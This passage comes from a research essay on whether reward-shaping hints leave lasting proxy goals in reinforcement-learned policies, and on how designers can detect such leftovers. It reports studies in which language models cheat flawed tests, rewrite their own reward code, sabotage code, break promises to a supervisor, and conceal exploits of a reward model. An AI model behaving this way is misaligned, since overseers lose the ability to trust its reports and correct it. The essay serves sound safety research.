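If programs with and without the wrapper pass equally often, the slope is zero and only chance changes how often the model adds it. Even a harmful habit can last, because a model that nearly always adds the wrapper seldom writes a program without it. Suppose the wrapper lowers the pass rate by one percentage point. The slope is −0.0025 when the model adds it half the time but only about −0.00001 when it adds it 99.9 per cent of the time, so the true reward initially acts about 250 times more slowly in the second case.

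Other parts of the training can remove a habit that doesn't lower the reward. A KL penalty pulls the policy back towards its reference model, which helps remove the habit if the reference is the original model. If the designer replaces the reference with the model from the end of the hint phase, the penalty preserves the habit.

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) expect policies to be more likely to learn a goal the more consistently it correlates with reward. For example, a curiosity reward might teach a policy to seek novel states even when doing so conflicts with what people want. By this reasoning, a hint that a designer uses in hundreds of different tasks is more likely to leave a goal behind than a hint for one puzzle.

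### Proxies that survive a correct reward

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed that a policy can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Their agent's only reward in the video game CoinRun was 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the team moved it, the agent usually ignored it and ran competently to the end.

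In another game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent often collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and it had never earned reward for collecting one. Collecting keys resembles a milestone in partial credit, since it is a useful step that comes sooner and more often than the final success.

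These experiments support the second and third premises, but they involve neither a hint nor annealing. They also make it harder to identify what a hint leaves behind, because a policy can learn a proxy goal without one. Langosco and colleagues expect policies to learn a proxy more easily if it is denser than the true objective. If so, an auxiliary reward for collecting keys might only strengthen a proxy goal that the policy would have learned anyway.

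### When one reward replaces another

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an earlier goal survives training on a later one. Their agents moved through small mazes, earning 1 point for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape and losing 0.1 points for each step that did not reach it. Twelve agents trained on a single object for 3 million steps. Copies then trained on a second object for another 3 million steps, producing 96 two-stage agents. The researchers placed each agent in mazes with two objects, 100 times for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

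The agents had fairly consistent preferences. A single score per object correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for testing. Features of the first goal still attracted the agents after the second stage, even when the second goal did not share them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents' attraction to it grew, and their attraction to the new feature increased less.

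Brown and Young explain these results with a model in which training adjusts a few hidden values only as far as the current task requires. In a simplified version, each feature has a value, and an object's score is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training raises both values by the same amount until the goal's score is 1.

| Values after training on | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
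| Red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The ring's value rises by only 0.25, because red already contributes half of the required score. The cross keeps its value because the second stage has no crosses to avoid. In this simplified version, a red cross then scores 1.25 and a red ring scores 1, so the agent would prefer its old goal to the one it trained on last.

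In Brown and Young's design, the switch was sudden, neither goal served as a hint for the other, and the first object was absent from the second stage. In the date-sorting task, programs that pass only nine tests remain possible after the hint disappears, but they earn no reward under the pass/fail scheme. Annealing a proxy under these conditions should remove more of its influence on the policy than Brown and Young's design could.

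Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, ran a closer test on language models. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems with a flawed set of tests. A program could pass these tests without solving the problem, for example by returning an object that compares as equal to anything. By the end of training, the model passed 86 per cent of the flawed tests but only 12 per cent of a complete set, and it cheated in about 65 per cent of attempts.

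In a further experiment, the team replaced the flawed reward with one based on the complete tests, and the cheating rate fell to 3 per cent. When they restored the flawed reward, cheating returned within 22 training steps, compared with 164 for a model trained from scratch. The retrained model could still explain, when prompted, how to exploit the flawed tests.

The correct reward had therefore suppressed the behaviour without erasing what the model had learned. That doesn't necessarily mean the model still had cheating as a goal. A model that cheats in 3 per cent of attempts has a 22 per cent chance of cheating at least once in a group of eight, so GRPO can quickly reinforce the behaviour again. The 3 per cent rate is the better measure of the model's tendency to cheat when cheating isn't rewarded, as distinct from its ability to cheat. The experiment switched the reward abruptly, and both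 rewards gave credit for each test passed, so it didn't test annealing towards a sparse objective.

Habits learned from one reward can also appear in tasks outside the training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models in an environment where they could cheat, then tested them on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate there rose from 3 to 38 per cent. But where the cheating depended on a cue in the prompt, it almost vanished without the cue. This suggests that removing a hint from the prompt may leave less of the behaviour behind than removing one from the reward, at least if the model has learned to connect the behaviour with the cue.

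### Anthropic's two studies of corrected training

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an older experiment by the AI company Anthropic, Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks with flawed rewards, starting with flattery of a user's political views. They then gave the models access to the code that computed their reward. The models rewrote it in well under 1 per cent of trials, although they had never been trained to do so. Retraining the models with corrected rewards for the early tasks made this tampering less common but did not eliminate it.

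The models are now several generations old, and the remaining misbehaviour was rare. Turner also takes the low rate as evidence that the models were not seeking reward for its own sake. The experiment is still relevant to the second premise, because the remaining misbehaviour appeared in a task that the correction did not cover.

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a clearer version of the same pattern in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in programming environments that Anthropic uses for its real models. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging code and cooperating with malicious users.

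Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts produced good behaviour in chat-like tests, but the misbehaviour persisted when the model worked as an agent. More varied prompts in the safety training were effective. So was telling the model during the original training that cheating was acceptable, which stopped the wider misbehaviour even though the model still learned to cheat. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cautions that this last method can still generalise in undesirable ways.

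Neither Anthropic study annealed a hint. Both began with rewards that the model could exploit, and the later study corrected the model with a different kind of training instead of repairing the original reward. A well-chosen hint may never reward anything so harmful. But the studies suggest that good behaviour on the corrected tasks does not show that the correction worked everywhere.

Related work on fine-tuning gives mixed results. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful examples, then on good ones. Little misbehaviour remained in most of the 144 combinations it tried for one Qwen model. However, in *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that the apparently rapid recovery in such experiments largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. These studies used imitation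 instead of reward, so they resemble annealing only in that a corrective stage follows a harmful one.

### Whether shaping leaves different conventions

In cooperative games, shaping can leave behind habits that do no harm during training. For example, two cooks who always pass on the left work as well together as two who always pass on the right. The true reward is the same for both conventions, so if shaping happens to establish one, training on the true reward does not select against it. The habit lowers the reward only when a cook is paired with a partner who learned the other convention.

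Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, trained agents for Overcooked, a game in which players cook and deliver meals together. Agents received the sparse reward for deliveries. Shaping added rewards, weighted from 0 to 10, for six things, such as putting an ingredient in a pot or standing near the soup. The team then paired the agents with unfamiliar partners that had randomly chosen shaping weights.

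Their main method trained ten groups of agents, each with different shaping weights. Each group included one extra agent trained to cooperate with all the others, and the ten extra agents voted on every move. The table gives the average sparse reward with unfamiliar partners in three kitchens.

| Training | Random3 | Random0_Medium | Unident_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
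| Ten groups, same shaping | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Ten groups, random shapings | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| Ten groups, evenly spread shapings | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |
| Ten groups, shapings with the best predicted scores | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |

Voting accounts for much of the improvement over a single group, but varied shaping helped in every kitchen. This fits the idea that different shapings led to different conventions, and that agents that had learned several conventions could adapt to more partners.

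The study doesn't establish that explanation, because Powell and colleagues measured scores, not conventions. The partners had also trained with a different algorithm, which could have made them hard to work with regardless of their shaping. Some shapings may simply produce better cooks. The shapings with the best predicted scores did about as well as the evenly spread ones, even though they covered only 63 per cent of the range of weights, compared with 97 per cent.

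The team describes no annealing, so it is also unclear whether the conventions outlast the shaping. A direct test would be to reduce the shaping weights to zero, continue training on deliveries alone, and then swap partners between groups trained with different shaping. If agents scored well with partners from their own group but badly with equally skilled partners from other groups, the shaping would have had a lasting effect. Swapping partners among agents trained with identical shaping would show how much of the mismatch arises by chance.

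### Whether varied training removes the residue

A designer can answer the argument most directly by making its third premise false, using training tasks where the proxy and the true objective conflict. In CoinRun, surprisingly few such tasks were enough to change what the agent learned. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often in the test levels, even though running to the right could have lowered its average training reward by at most 0.2 points out of 10 per level.

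The variation doesn't have to cover every case. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, the agent found coins anywhere. In a maze, however, an agent trained with cheese in the top right corner still relied on the location until Langosco and colleagues spread the cheese over quite a large area. How much variation is needed evidently depends on the task and on how easily the network learns each feature.

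The final phase of annealing should therefore include tasks where following the hint fails. In the date-sorting example, these would be tasks where a safe approach passes nine tests and a risky one sometimes passes all ten. The policy must still try the risky approach occasionally, or these tasks will have no effect.

The designer has to anticipate the conflict, and some correlations may survive even when the training tasks vary widely. Ngo and colleagues give the example of acquiring resources, which is useful for so many purposes that varied training might reinforce it everywhere. Correcting only the visible behavior may not help either. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) repeatedly added rules against the loopholes that its models found, but later solutions often followed the wording of the new rules and still used the same loophole, because the reward itself had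 not changed.

### Whether policies come to pursue the reward itself

Another reply is that a capable policy might learn to pursue whatever earns reward. Its behaviour would then follow the annealing schedule, and the policy would drop the old proxy as soon as it recognised that the proxy no longer earned reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on a discussion forum, records the writer Gwern's objection to Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

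Turner has since accepted part of this possibility, noting in *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* that language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about how to get it. Turner still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a model that reliably prefers reward to completing the task. A model that finds an unintended way to pass the tests would not refute this prediction, because it may be trying to pass the tests rather than to get reward.

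Højmark and colleagues, from the research organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested a related idea. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its beliefs about what a grader rewards change its behaviour. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents such as news articles and academic papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards a behaviour f and the developer prefers its opposite, while the other learned the reverse. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, defines

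grader gap = (rate of f when the grader rewards f) − (rate of f when the grader rewards the opposite)

The models were checkpoints from a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the rates were 87 per cent with the task grader and 9 per cent with the honesty grader. The gap had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points.

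This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what it believes is rewarded. It does not show that reward is the model's ultimate aim, since the definition also covers a model that seeks approval as a means to another goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking may be at least as plausible.

A reward-seeking policy would be a poor solution to residue. It would stop following the proxy when the reward changed, but it could start again if it inferred that the grader was using the proxy again. Varied training might not correct this, because the policy would behave identically to one that pursues the true objective whenever the grader rewards that objective.

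### How a designer could check

To find out what a hint left behind, the designer needs to compare the policy with one trained without the hint. Training should otherwise be identical, including the starting model and the tasks, and the two policies should score about equally well on the true objective. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) explains why this comparison matters, citing Edward Tolman's experiments on latent learning, in which earlier learning could stay invisible until a reward made it useful. The designer needs several runs of each kind because two policies can also differ by chance.

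Sparse reward makes it hard to compare policies trained with and without the hint, because a learner without it may never succeed. One solution is to choose tasks that are just easy enough to learn without the hint. Sun and colleagues did this comparison on DELTA's pattern-matching problems, where a model could make progress with or without the warm-up. They compared how fast the two models learned, but the same design could test whether the models behave differently on new problems.

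If no learner succeeds without a hint, the designer can compare policies trained with two different hints, such as partial credit and easier tasks. A consistent difference between the policies would show that at least one of the hints had a lasting effect. Finding no difference would be less informative, because both hints might have left the same habit.

When the final reward is dense enough to learn from directly, a policy trained on it from scratch can serve as the comparison. This policy was never trained on the earlier reward, so any flaw it shows must come from the final reward or the training tasks. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrected flawed rewards and trained policies from scratch on the corrected versions. These policies were nearly optimal in simulations of traffic control, blood-sugar monitoring and a pandemic, although much longer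 training made the blood-sugar policy worse.

The next step is to test the policies on tasks where the proxy and the true objective conflict. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scores its policies on both goals in such tasks and checks that they perform well on ordinary ones. Suppose each new programming task offers the earlier choice between approach A, which always passes nine of the ten tests, and approach B, which sometimes passes all ten. A model that always picks A scores higher on the proxy, and one that always picks B scores higher on the true objective. A model that scores close to zero on both probably can't do either, so its failure is weak evidence about its goal.

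If only the model trained with partial credit prefers A, the hint is the likely cause. If both models prefer A, the cause may lie in the tasks, as it did in CoinRun. If a policy follows the proxy in only 1 per cent of conflict tasks, the designer needs about 300 such tasks for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once. A conflict task can no longer serve as a test once the designer adds it to the training set.

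Another check, modelled on the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, is to bring the hint back briefly. If the old behaviour returns much faster than a policy without that history learns it, some trace of the hint remained. The designer should do this on a copy of the model, since the test reinforces the behaviour.

All of these checks are less reliable if the model can recognise a test. This is partly why Højmark and colleagues changed their models' beliefs by fine-tuning instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt. A designer can also test a detection method on a model whose hidden goal is already known. For this purpose, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a model that exploits the biases of a reward model and conceals that it does so (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).
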